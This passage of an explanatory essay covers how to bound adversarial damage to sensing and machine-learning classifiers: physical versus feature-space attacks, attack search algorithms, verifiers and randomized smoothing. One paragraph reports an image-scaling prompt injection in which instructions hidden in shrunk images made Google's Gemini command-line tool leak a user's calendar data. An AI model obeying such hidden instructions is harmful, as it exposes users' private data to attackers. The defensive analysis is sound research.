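The attack only adds code, so it leaves the malicious part intact. The additions are also harder to strip out because they are real, connected code. Pierazzi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which only added entries to the app's manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components. A defender could find and remove those entries by looking for permissions the code never uses.

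Pierazzi and colleagues worked with about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. They automatically generated thousands of evasive apps, taking a few minutes each on average. The attack also worked against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads weight more evenly across features so that an attacker has to change more of them.

Pierazzi and colleagues show that having to produce a working program did not keep the damage small, so a defender would have been wrong to dismiss feature attacks on DREBIN as unrealistic. The real attack may still have failed in some cases where a feature attack would have succeeded, because transplanted code brings side-effect features with it that could spoil some attempts.

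Two properties of DREBIN helped the attacker. Adding one feature to an app has little effect on the others. For example, an app can gain a web address without losing a permission. The attacker was also not limited to small changes, because an app can carry a great deal of extra code and still work. In the Wi-Fi tests, by contrast, the rules linked every subcarrier to its neighbours and every moment to the next.

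### What determines the size of the gap

The ties between features reduce the damage only if they block changes that would mislead the classifier. In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier's score was 3a − 4b and each attacker had a budget of 1. The feature attacker could lower the score by 5, but the physical attacker, who had to move a and b together, could lower it by only 0.71, or 14% as much.

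If the score were 3a + 4b instead, the feature attacker could still lower it by 5. The physical attacker could now lower it by 4.95, or 99% as much, by subtracting 0.71 from both features. Changing only the classifier almost closes the gap between the two attackers.

#### Ties that an attacker can work around

An attacker who controls more inputs can get around some of the ties between them by changing several inputs consistently. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues measured this effect in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), using data from Melbourne's pedestrian counters. The 58 counters cover only 1.18% of the city's walkable street segments, and a model estimates pedestrian flow on the rest.

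People do not appear or vanish at a junction, so as many should leave it as enter it, apart from those who come or go through places such as building entrances, stations and car parks. If an attacker makes one counter report an extra 50 people an hour, those people have to come from somewhere and go somewhere.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues built two versions of the system. The plain version raises an alarm when the counts differ too much from its predictions. The other version also learns the conservation rule during training and checks for violations. They set both versions to the same false alarm rate, then simulated an attacker who knew the whole model and tried to distort the estimated flows as much as possible without setting off the alarm.

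Their *attack margin* is the proportion of the worst distortion found that the conservation rule removes:

margin = 1 − (distortion with the rule / distortion without it)

| Counters the attacker controls | Distortion without the rule | Distortion with the rule | Attack margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 58 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 0.54 |
| 20 of 58 | 62.8% | about 51% | 0.19 |

The percentages are shares of the city's estimated pedestrian traffic that the attacker put in the wrong place. An attacker with one counter can rarely invent a believable flow of people, but with 20 they can make neighbouring counters give consistent readings for a crowd that does not exist.

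The margin is related to the gap between a feature attacker and a realistic one, but it compares a system with the rule to one without it, instead of comparing two attackers on the same classifier. It also measures errors in an estimate rather than wrong labels. The figures come from one attack algorithm, and Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues say that a stronger one would lower the margin.

By the study's calculation, the conservation rule removes about 41% of the independent directions in which an attacker could distort the flows undetected, whether the attacker controls one counter or 20. Yet the margin falls from 0.54 with one counter to 0.19 with 20, because the changes that the rule still allows do more damage when the attacker controls more counters.

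The rule also has to match the real system. With five compromised counters, the margin was 0.39. When the researchers replaced the street network with one that linked nearby places, the margin fell to 0.09, although the system still detected simple attacks almost as well. The replacement model required nearby flows to be similar, which an attacker can easily arrange, and it no longer tracked where people could walk.

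#### Changes that the classifier ignores

A realistic attacker may also change the features a great deal without affecting the decision. In the industrial traffic study, the timing attack with shifts of up to a second moved an average of 78.4% of the targeted packets into a different window. For four kinds of attack traffic in ToN-IoT, including port scans and password guessing, it still hid at most 1.4% of the windows that the detectors had caught. Ennaji and colleagues found that packets did change windows in these cases, but the features did not always change enough to alter the label.

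The same method was far more successful in DataSense against low-rate denial-of-service attacks, which tie up a server by holding many slow connections open. It hid between 79% and 96% of the windows, depending on the classifier and the type of attack. Part of that success came from emptying windows, which left the detector nothing to classify. The attacker had the same ability to shift packets in time in both datasets, but the traffic fell differently across the windows, and the detectors' decisions depended on this to different degrees.

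Redesigning the feature extraction can change both influences, even if the sensor and the attacker stay the same. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested only classifiers that read CSI amplitudes. A system that uses Doppler shifts or velocity profiles combines many readings into each feature, which changes how the features depend on one another and which patterns the classifier can rely on. The researchers expect that such systems may differ in robustness, so the reductions of a half and three quarters may not apply.

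## When can a physical attack exceed the bound?

A physical attack can exceed the bound when it moves the features farther than the feature attacker's budget allows. Physical attackers face different limits, such as power, access and the risk that someone notices, so a change that takes them almost no effort can be very large in feature space.

A physical attack can exceed the bound for the classifier with the score 3a − 4b. With a budget of 1, the feature attacker could not flip the label at (4, 1.5), where the clean score is 6, and the bound over the three recordings was 67%. Suppose the physical attacker still has to move a and b together but can move them by up to 7. Raising both by 7 lowers the score to −1 and flips the label. The other two labels also flip, so the actual damage is 100%. The proof still holds, but its containment condition is not met because this change has a length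 of 7√2, or about 9.9, far outside a ball of radius 1.

The defender could raise the budget to 9.9, which gives a valid bound of 100%, but this method can overstate the damage. If the attacker could move a and b by only 5, the ball would need a radius of 7.07, and the bound would still be 100%. If the defender instead defined the reachable set as equal shifts of a and b by up to 5, the score at (4, 1.5) would never fall below 1. The bound would then be 67%, which is exactly the damage this attacker can do.

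### Multiplying the channel estimate

In Wi-Fi sensing, multiplication is a change of this kind. If altered firmware in the router scales the pilot x by a factor α on a subcarrier whose true channel is h, the receiver still divides by x and gets the estimate

ĥ′ = αh + n/x

Apart from the noise, the estimate is α times the correct value, which is what the receiver would measure in a room that passes that frequency α times as strongly.

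Li and colleagues checked this relation with two software-defined radios. On one subcarrier, the clean amplitude averaged 1.19. Factors of 0.5, 2 and 3 gave amplitudes of 0.65, 2.35 and 3.59, close to the 0.60, 2.39 and 3.58 that exact multiplication would produce.

Thirty-five volunteers took part in a three-month test of the attack in an apartment, an office and a balcony. They did six activities, including walking, squatting and raising their arms, while the receiver measured 52 subcarriers. One neural network recognised the activity and another identified the person. Without an attack, the first was right 96.57% of the time and the second 94.85%.

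Li and colleagues used a universal attack, with one fixed set of factors for each label they wanted the classifier to return. They kept every factor between 0.5 and 3 so that the receiver could still decode the packets. In a test, the attack raised packet loss only from 14.24% to 16.23%.

| Task | Chosen label with no attack | Chosen label, factors applied to stored data | Chosen label, over the air |
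|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | 0.58% | nearly 100% | 90.47% |
| Identification | 1.02% | 98.63% | 83.83% |

The attack performed about 10 percentage points worse on activities and 15 points worse on identification when it was physically transmitted than when it was applied digitally. The digital attacker in this comparison could use the same factors as the transmitter, so the digital test included the transmitter's main ability, and the physical attack did not exceed the digital result.

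These rates are for an attacker who has a copy of the classifier. In smaller activity tests, the success rate fell to 65.98% when the attacker had trained a copy on different people, and to 20.01% when the target was a transformer, a different type of network. Li and colleagues give 18% as the success rate for random guessing.

### Does an additive budget cover multiplication?

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes treat this attack as additive, with δ = (α − 1)x, which works only if the budget is large enough. Halving every value fits within their 5 dB budget but not their 10 or 20 dB budgets. Multiplying every value by 3 is a 200% change, which none of their budgets allows.

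An attacker who scales only some subcarriers uses less of the budget. If all 52 subcarriers are equally strong, tripling one changes the overall signal by 2/√52, or 28%. That exceeds the 20 dB budget but is within the 10 dB budget. At 5 dB, the attacker could triple four subcarriers.

#### What normalisation does to the arithmetic

In all of these figures, x is the raw amplitudes. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measure their budgets on normalised features, where the formula (α − 1)x no longer describes the attack. Suppose a subcarrier's amplitude A has a mean μ of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 0.2. A reading of 1 becomes a feature of 0. If the attacker halves the reading, the feature becomes (0.5 − 1)/0.2, or −2.5, and multiplying 0 by a factor can't produce that value.

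In general, a feature v = (A − μ)/σ changes by

(α − 1)A/σ = (α − 1)(v + μ/σ)

The second term in the brackets is the one that the simple formula leaves out, and it is often the larger. If the features of a recording average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the perturbation's length as a share of the features' length is

|α − 1| · √(1 + (μ/σ)²)

If the mean is five standard deviations, the square root is about 5.1, so halving every amplitude changes the features by 255% of their length. This far exceeds even the 5 dB budget.

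| Budget | Factors it covers, raw amplitudes | Factors it covers, normalised features with μ/σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.998 to 1.002 |
| 20 dB | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 10 dB | 0.68 to 1.32 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| 5 dB | 0.44 to 1.56 | 0.89 to 1.11 |

The ratio of 5 is only an illustration. Steadier subcarriers have a higher ratio, and for them the budget covers an even narrower range of factors.

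There is a catch that works in the defender's favour. The table assumes that μ and σ come from clean training data and stay fixed. If the system instead computes them afresh from each recording, a constant factor multiplies the amplitude, the mean and the standard deviation alike, and cancels:

(αA − αμ)/(ασ) = (A − μ)/σ

Normalising a recording with a separate mean and standard deviation for each subcarrier would cancel scaling factors even if they differed between subcarriers, whereas using one mean and standard deviation for the whole recording would cancel only a factor common to all subcarriers. Practice seems to vary. A Wi-Fi sensing tutorial from Tsinghua University normalises each data sample as it loads it, while Gopalakrishnan and Hailes normalise each subcarrier but do not specify which recordings supply the mean and standard deviation. The same altered pilots could therefore be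 far outside the budget for one system and have almost no effect on another.

#### Has a real attack exceeded the budget?

No one has shown that the pilot attack can exceed the bound. Besides limiting the factors, Li and colleagues' algorithm caps the perturbation at 5% of the signal's length during the search. This is about 26 dB, which would fit within a 20 dB budget on raw amplitudes. They do not report the length of the final perturbations, either raw or after normalisation. Their calibration test shows that a transmitter can apply a factor of 3, so an attacker can reach signals well outside these budgets. It is unknown whether their successful attacks needed to exceed the budgets.

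The success rates of the two studies cannot settle it either. Both tested universal perturbations, which makes these the closest results to compare:

| | Li and colleagues | Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, without channel rules |
|---|---|---|
| How the perturbation reached the classifier | Over the air | Added to stored features |
| Data | Their own, 52 subcarriers, three locations | NTU-Fi, 114 subcarriers for each of three antenna pairs, one laboratory |
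| Classifiers | One design for each task | Average of five designs |
| Limit | Factors from 0.5 to 3, with a 5% cap during the search | 10 dB, or 32% of the features' length |
| Success on activities | 90.47%, chosen label | 59.1%, any wrong label |
| Success on identification | 83.83%, chosen label | 0.6%, chosen label |

On identification, the physical attack succeeded about 140 times as often as the supposedly stronger feature attack. The feature attack's budget may have excluded the harmful features, but the gap could equally reflect differences in the people, classifiers or search algorithms. Finding out would require running both attacks against the same classifier.

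#### Repairing the bound

Enlarging the ball to cover every permitted factor would repair the bound but could raise it to 100%. With μ/σ = 5, a factor of 3 on all subcarriers requires a budget of about ten times the features' length. Two unrelated recordings lie only about 1.4 lengths apart, so a ball that large would contain genuine recordings of every activity.

Describing the attacker's set directly makes more sense. The defender lets the feature attacker choose one factor between 0.5 and 3 for each subcarrier, applies the factors to the stored channel estimates, and runs the normal feature extraction. A small ball around each result allows for noise. The maximum damage over this set is a valid bound for the pilot attack. It may be well below 100%, because the attacker chooses 52 numbers instead of tens of thousands.

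### A second transmitter

An attacker with a separate transmitter does add something to the channel estimate, but even then the budget may be too small. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, describe an attacker who transmits a perturbation while a legitimate device sends its packets. The receiver's estimate becomes

h + gp

where p is the perturbation as the attacker sends it and g is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. Their limit applies to p. What reaches the classifier depends on gp, and g grows as the attacker moves closer to the receiver. If the defender sets ε from the size of p alone, an attacker with a strong enough channel exceeds it without sending anything larger.

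Cao and colleagues also limit the largest entry of the perturbation instead of its total length. The two limits differ greatly when there are many features. In the NTU-Fi example, changing each of the 85,500 features by 0.2 satisfies a per-entry limit of 0.2, but the perturbation's length is about 58, twice what the 20 dB budget allows. To restore containment, the defender needs a limit on the product gp, based on the attacker's maximum possible transmit power and strongest possible channel, and has to convert it into the measure that the budget uses.

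### Feature extraction that magnifies small changes

Raw-input attackers can also exceed a small budget if feature extraction turns a minor edit into a major change in the features. Quiring (2021) studied this in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*, using programs that identify who wrote a piece of source code from its style. The tests used code by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight competition problems.

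Quiring's attack rewrote the code automatically without changing what it did. For most files, it added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, out of an average of 74. In most cases, these edits altered about half of the features used by one of the two identification methods, partly because that method weights each feature by how often it appears relative to the others. The attack made this method fail in 99.2% of the cases it had originally got right.

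A defender who assumed that small edits change few features might have set a budget of, say, 5% of the features and missed most of these attacks. The budget should instead limit the number of edits. The reachable set then consists of the features of every version of the program that an attacker can produce within that limit.

#### Images that change when they shrink

Image classifiers usually need pictures of a fixed size, so the software shrinks larger ones first. Some shrinking methods ignore most of the pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, for instance, keeps only one pixel in 16. An attacker who alters only the kept pixels can control what the small image shows, while the full-size picture still looks close to the original to a person.

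The small image can then be what Quiring calls "a perfect image of the target class". It differs from the correct small image as much as two unrelated photographs do, so it falls outside any small perturbation budget. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the output size, and nothing about the classifier. Training the classifier to resist small perturbations would not help, because its input would be a clear picture of the wrong thing.

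Increasing ε enough to cover this attack raises the bound to 100% for any classifier that uses more than one label. Repairing the extraction step is more useful. Area scaling averages all 16 pixels in each block, so an attacker who changes one pixel by the full range of 255 moves the average by only about 16. Quiring also developed a filter that takes each pixel the scaling method would read and replaces it with the median of its neighbours.

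Area scaling can be enough for a defender who worries only about targeted attacks. Quiring found that traces of the attack remained in the small image. They no longer made the classifier return the attacker's label, but it sometimes returned another wrong one. A defender whose loss counts every wrong label therefore still needs a budget for the traces.

Four years later, the weakness was still present in commercial products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes images with written instructions that become legible only after shrinking. The researchers used one to make Google's Gemini command-line tool, configured to act without asking the user, send the user's calendar data to an attacker. They also targeted Google Assistant and Vertex AI Studio, which showed the user the full-size image while the model read the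 small one.

The damage in that case was a leak, which a misclassification rate would not have measured. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the image that the model receives, and requiring confirmation before any sensitive action. Limiting upload size removes the shrinking step, which magnifies the change. Requiring confirmation limits the damage even when the attacker controls the model's entire input.

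### Attacks spread over time

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes test each recording separately, with each one neatly cut to a single activity. They leave attacks on continuous sensing to future work, including slow drift and attacks on systems that keep learning. A bound for single recordings can fail in at least two ways when the attacker has more time.

The first problem arises when the bound covers single recordings but an attacker gets several recordings per attempt. Suppose a door lock identifies people by their gait, makes ten recordings during each visit and opens if any one of them matches the householder. The defender has proved that an attacker can succeed on at most 5% of recordings. Over 100 visits there are 1,000 recordings, so up to 50 can succeed, and each could fall in a different visit. The intruder could then get in on half of the visits without breaking the 5% bound. To bound break-ins,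 the defender has to treat each whole visit as one example and set the loss to 1 if the door opens at any point.

The second problem arises when the system updates itself. For example, a recogniser might retrain every night on the previous day's recordings while an attacker raises all raw amplitudes by 1% each day. Each change fits a 40 dB budget when measured from the day before, but after 70 days the amplitudes have doubled. The classifier has changed as well, so the old bound no longer applies. The defender can measure the budget from a fixed set of trusted recordings and recompute the bound after each update. A stricter analysis would search over whole sequences of perturbations and include the retraining.

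### Harm that builds up in a control loop

In a control system, the readings determine an action, and the action affects the next readings. For example, a lane-keeping car estimates its position from camera images and steers accordingly. The car can leave the road if each estimate is wrong by a few centimetres, even though no single frame looks like a failure and there may be no label to get wrong.

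Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2024), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, define damage as pushing the plant, meaning the machine under control, out of its safe region without setting off an alarm. They reject the usual small limit on perturbation size because an attacker who has taken over the sensors has no reason to stay within it, and a stealthy attack may need perturbations that grow gradually. In the lane example, the attacker supplies a sequence of images that would be correct for a car in a slightly different position, and the network may read every one accurately.

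Under certain conditions, a physical attack on a control system can provably succeed whatever detector the defender uses. The damage depends on how fast the system drifts from its normal state when nothing corrects it. The faster the controller brings the system back to that state, the better the attack can hide. Good control performance therefore doesn't show that a system is safe from this attacker.

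A small error can build up even if it never grows from one step to the next. A theorem by ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes this for linear systems. Suppose the attack adds a constant error c to the system's estimate of its own state at each step, and the plant multiplies any existing error by λ before the next step. After k steps, the total error has the size

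c(λ + λ² + … + λᵏ)

With c = 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on λ:

| λ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 1.3 | 274 |

When λ is below 1, the error levels off. At 1 it grows steadily, and above 1 it grows geometrically. The average shift the detector can observe stays the same, so a detector that tests each step separately has no more evidence at step 100 than at step 1. In a vehicle simulation, an attack by ud din and colleagues moved a car 2.51 metres out of its lane while evading five intrusion detectors.

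The bound on misclassification does not cover such a car, so the defender needs a different loss, such as the greatest distance from the lane centre during the drive. The reachable set has to contain sequences of false readings, and the calculation has to include the controller and the plant. For λ = 0.9, limiting the error added at each step to 0.1 is enough, because the total can never exceed 0.9 however long the attack lasts. For λ = 1 or more, a limit on each step gives no finite bound unless the defender also limits the number of steps, for instance by regularly correcting the position with a sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

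## Does a measured attack success rate give the bound?

Even when the reachable set contains every physical attack, the defender must find the worst point in that set for each recording to get a valid bound. Researchers usually search for it with an attack algorithm and report how often the algorithm succeeded. That attack success rate is a lower limit on the feature attacker's worst-case error, because the algorithm can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists.

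Suppose an algorithm fools a classifier on 40 of 100 recordings, and a perfect search would have fooled it on 60. With containment, a physical attacker can fool it on at most 60, but nothing keeps that attacker below 40. If Eve's transmitter can reach harmful points for 50 recordings, including some that the algorithm missed, the physical damage is 10 points higher than the measured rate. If she can reach them for only 20, it is 20 points lower. Two inequalities hold:

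attack success rate ≤ feature attacker's worst-case error

physical damage ≤ feature attacker's worst-case error

Neither of them relates the success rate to physical damage. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report an average success rate of 53.5% for unrestricted attacks on NTU-Fi activities, but the damage from the best real transmission could be higher or lower, even if that transmission stays within their budgets.

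### How attack algorithms search

Most white-box attacks are versions of the search introduced earlier, usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly adjusts δ in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks δ whenever it exceeds the budget. The search can start from the clean features or from a random point in the ball.

For the classifier with the score 3a − 4b, the best direction is the same everywhere, so PGD goes straight to the worst point. For a neural network, the best direction varies from point to point, and one that looks promising at the start may not lead to the worst point. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimated how vulnerable classifiers are.

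Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), the version used in the Wi-Fi study. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step length, and its results depend heavily on the length chosen. APGD starts with steps of length 2ε, the full width of the ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step length if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step length if the best loss has stopped improving and the previous checkpoint left the step length unchanged. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

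In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm therefore explores widely for at least the first fifth of the run before it concentrates on one area.

### Why a search can miss harmful perturbations

An algorithm that follows the gradient can't tell which way to move when the gradient is zero. This can happen with cross-entropy, the usual loss, if the classifier is extremely confident. When the correct label's score is at least 200 higher than every other score, the other labels have probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰ or less, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

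Croce and Hein found an image classifier for which almost every entry of the gradient came out as zero, so PGD barely worked. They then divided all the classifier's scores by a constant. This changes none of its decisions, but it restored the gradient, and PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness. They also designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

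−(z_y − z_o) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct label's score, z_o is the highest score among the other labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is −0.5. Scores of 1,000, 700 and 400 give the same loss. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used this type of loss for identification but cross-entropy for activity recognition.

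A weak attack may also stop at a local optimum far from the global one, as *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) warns. Suppose the loss inside the ball has two peaks, and the label changes only near the top of the higher one. An attack that starts on the slope of the lower peak climbs to its top and stays there, because every small step from there lowers the loss.

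Restarting the search from other random points helps. If one starting point in five leads to the taller hill, five random starts have a 67% chance of finding it. Ten have an 89% chance, so they would still miss it in about one in nine of these recordings.

More steps do not necessarily make an attack stronger. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with a fixed step length tended to level off at a poor result, even after 1,000 steps. The choice of loss could matter more. When the change to each pixel value was limited, APGD reduced the average accuracy of 43 image classifiers to 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the new loss. The difference was marginal for classifiers trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, the measure used in the Wi-Fi study.

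Two implementations of APGD can also give very different results. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise a benchmark of 102 attacks that scores each one by how closely it matches the best result any tested attack achieved, over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

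Because different attacks fail in different cases, Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks into a package called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed defences. In all but two cases, it reduced accuracy below what the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10%.

AutoAttack is still a search, though. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high accuracy under AutoAttack may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. They built combinations of attacks that come closer to the best known result when given more computation. With a limit on Euclidean length, the combination that used the least computation did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences. The best known result is only the best from a large pool of attacks, so even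 matching it leaves the distance to the true worst case unknown.

### Signs of missed attacks in the Wi-Fi data

In the CSI-Bench identification results, average attack success was 2.2% without the channel rules and 5.4% with them. Perturbations that follow the rules fit the same budget, so the attack without the rules could have used them too, and its true worst-case success rate must be at least as high. Its lower measured rate suggests that it missed perturbations that would have worked.

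This inference requires both averages to cover the same settings. Otherwise, the constrained average might be higher simply because it included more of the large budgets. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes do not list the settings behind each average, but they group the same results in three ways, which allows a check:

| Grouping | Average success in each group | Mean of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Four budgets, from 40 dB to 5 dB | 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.4%, 13.4% | 3.8% |
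| Five classifiers | 0.0%, 5.6%, 4.9%, 8.0%, 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Without and with the channel rules | 2.2%, 5.4% | 3.8% |

The means agree, which is consistent with the researchers having run both kinds of attack on every classifier at every budget, so that both averages cover the same 20 combinations. If both kinds of attack also used the same recordings, the unconstrained attacker's true average success rate is at least 5.4%, and the search found at most about 41% of the possible successes.

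Success varied widely between settings, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 11.7 points. This does not weaken the inference, which compares two searches of the same recordings and does not generalise from a sample. Smoothing the perturbation may have helped the constrained search by keeping it out of narrow local optima, but the study did not test this.

The multilayer perceptron may also be less robust than it seemed. On NTU-Fi activities, white-box attacks on it had an average success rate of only 4.2% over four budgets, with and without the rules. Even if every success came at the largest budget, 5 dB, the average there was at most 16.8%. Yet the universal attack, which must use one perturbation for all recordings, averaged 34.3% at 10 dB.

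A white-box attacker with a 5 dB budget could have used that universal perturbation on almost any recording, because 5 dB allows a perturbation 1.8 times as large. Unless the two tests counted successes differently, the white-box search must have missed many attacks on this classifier.

### Calculating the worst case exactly

Some systems are simple enough that no search is necessary. For a linear classifier, the largest possible drop in the score is ε times the length of the weight vector. For the toy Wi-Fi classifier with a 20 dB budget, that was 8,550, so a correctly classified recording is vulnerable only if its score is within 8,550 of zero. The defender can count the vulnerable recordings and add those the classifier already gets wrong to get the exact worst-case error.

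*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) calculates a worst case for a system that combines many sensors. In the simulations, 50 sensors measure a vehicle's position, and the attacker can make the compromised ones report any value. The system predicts what a genuine sensor should report and discards readings too far from the prediction. The most damaging attack puts every false reading just inside the permitted range.

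Fang and colleagues then added a second check. It sorts the readings into narrow bands by their distance from the prediction, and removes some readings from any band that holds more than genuine data normally would. The worst attack, which they call a water-filling attack, now fills the most damaging band to its limit, then the next, and so on.

For example, suppose three bands shift a reading by 3, 2 and 1 units and have room for two, three and five false readings. An attacker with four sensors gets the largest total shift, 10, by putting two readings in the first band and two in the second. A fifth sensor adds only 2, and a sixth only 1.

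In the results below, errors are in units of 0.00001 on the study's normalised scale, and the attacker controls 40 of the 50 sensors.

| Protection | Error with no attack | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Range check only | 2.25 | 83.4 |
| Narrower range, plus a loose limit on each band | 4.15 | 44.7 |
| Narrower range, plus a strict limit on each band | 5.24 | 18.6 |

With the strict limit, the worst error was the same whether the attacker controlled 20, 30 or 40 sensors, because the damaging bands were already full. Fang and colleagues argue that trying many attacks would have taken far more computation and never produced the worst case. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues did have to search for the worst distortion of Melbourne's pedestrian flows, so their figures are lower limits on the distortion an attacker could cause.

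The water-filling calculation works because the damage from each false reading is known in advance, so the readings can be ranked. There is no such ranking of perturbations for a deep network. The calculation also finds the worst attack for only one time step at a time. When the attacker kept pushing in the same direction for 300,000 steps instead of 150, the error under the strict limit rose from 18.6 to 60.0. The study measures errors in an estimated position, so it gives no limit on misclassification.

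### Proving that no perturbation works

A program called a verifier can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label a neural network gives an example. The share of examples it proves safe is the certified accuracy, and 100% minus this share is an upper limit on the worst-case error.

One of the simplest methods is interval bound propagation, which follows the lowest and highest possible value of every number through the network. Suppose the inputs a and b can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The first layer computes a + b and a − b, and the second computes the score

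3 + (a + b) − (a − b)

where a positive score gives the right label. Each first-layer number lies between −2 and 2, so the method calculates a lowest score of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and cannot prove that the example is safe. But the score simplifies to 3 + 2b, which never falls below 1. The method treated the two first-layer numbers as independent, although both contain the same a.

More precise verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In principle this can settle every example, but the time needed can grow exponentially. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show how much the outcome depends on the network. They attacked two networks of the same design with AutoAttack and then tried to verify them, allowing each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

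| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Range for the worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 27.6% to about 100% |
| On attacked images and interval bounds | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 31.6% to 34.9% |

For the first network, the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within its 1,000-second limit. This does not mean the images are vulnerable. The first network may well be the more robust of the two, but the attack results cannot establish that. The second network loses nine points of ordinary accuracy, but its worst-case error is known to within about three points.

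### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. It adds random noise to the features many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise on each feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, proves that if a noisy copy gets this label with probability p, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every perturbation with

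‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.58.

The formula comes from the least favourable case. A perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The move does the most harm if the boundary between the labels is flat and the cloud heads straight for it. The probability of the original label then falls to

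Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.25 can lower the probability from 99% to 91%, and one of length 0.5 can lower it to 63%. At 0.58 it reaches 50%, and the predicted label can change. A defender who knows only p cannot certify a larger ball, because the real boundary might be this flat one.

The defender has to estimate p from limited noisy copies. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that the standard procedure uses a lower confidence limit for p and gives no certificate if that limit is below 0.5. If 200 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.966, which gives a radius of 0.46 for σ = 0.25. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.80. A small radius may therefore reflect a small sample rather than a fragile classifier. Every certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

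#### Smoothing in the Wi-Fi study

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained smoothed versions of their five classifiers and tested them with a 10 dB attack that ran for 200 steps from each of ten starting points.

| Task and data | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, NTU-Fi | 93.7% | 82.1% | 28.6% |
| Activities, CSI-Bench | 77.8% | 39.1% | 22.5% |
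| Identification, NTU-Fi | 96.5% | 82.5% | 97.8% |
| Identification, CSI-Bench | 99.6% | 86.1% | 99.8% |

In the activity results, certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack because the two were measured with different perturbation budgets. If the classifier and budget were the same, this would mean that some certificates were wrong. On NTU-Fi activities, the average certified radius was 0.59, while a 10 dB attack may use a perturbation 32% as long as the features. If the features have a typical length of 292, that is about 92, or more than 150 times the certified radius. An attack of that size can succeed on a recording that is safe within 0.59 without contradicting the certificate.

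A radius of 0.59 corresponds to a budget of about 54 dB, far smaller than even the 40 dB budget in the study's weakest attacks. The certificates therefore give no upper limit on the worst-case error at 10 dB. The attack gives a lower limit of 71.4%, so the worst-case error is between 71.4% and 100%.

The exact ratio is uncertain because the study does not state σ and the radius may be in different units from the attack budget. The study's smoothing formula adds noise and then replaces negative values with zero. This suits raw amplitudes, which cannot be negative, but not normalised features, about half of which are negative. Even so, the radius would match a 10 dB budget only if the vector of all 85,500 numbers in a recording had a length of about 1.9.

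The identification results are odd in a different way, because accuracy is higher under attack than without one. If the attacker can leave the features unchanged, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed accuracy without an attack, so the two columns probably measure different things. The attacks were targeted, and the study may have counted any answer other than the attacker's chosen label as a successful defence.

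### How far apart are attacks and certificates?

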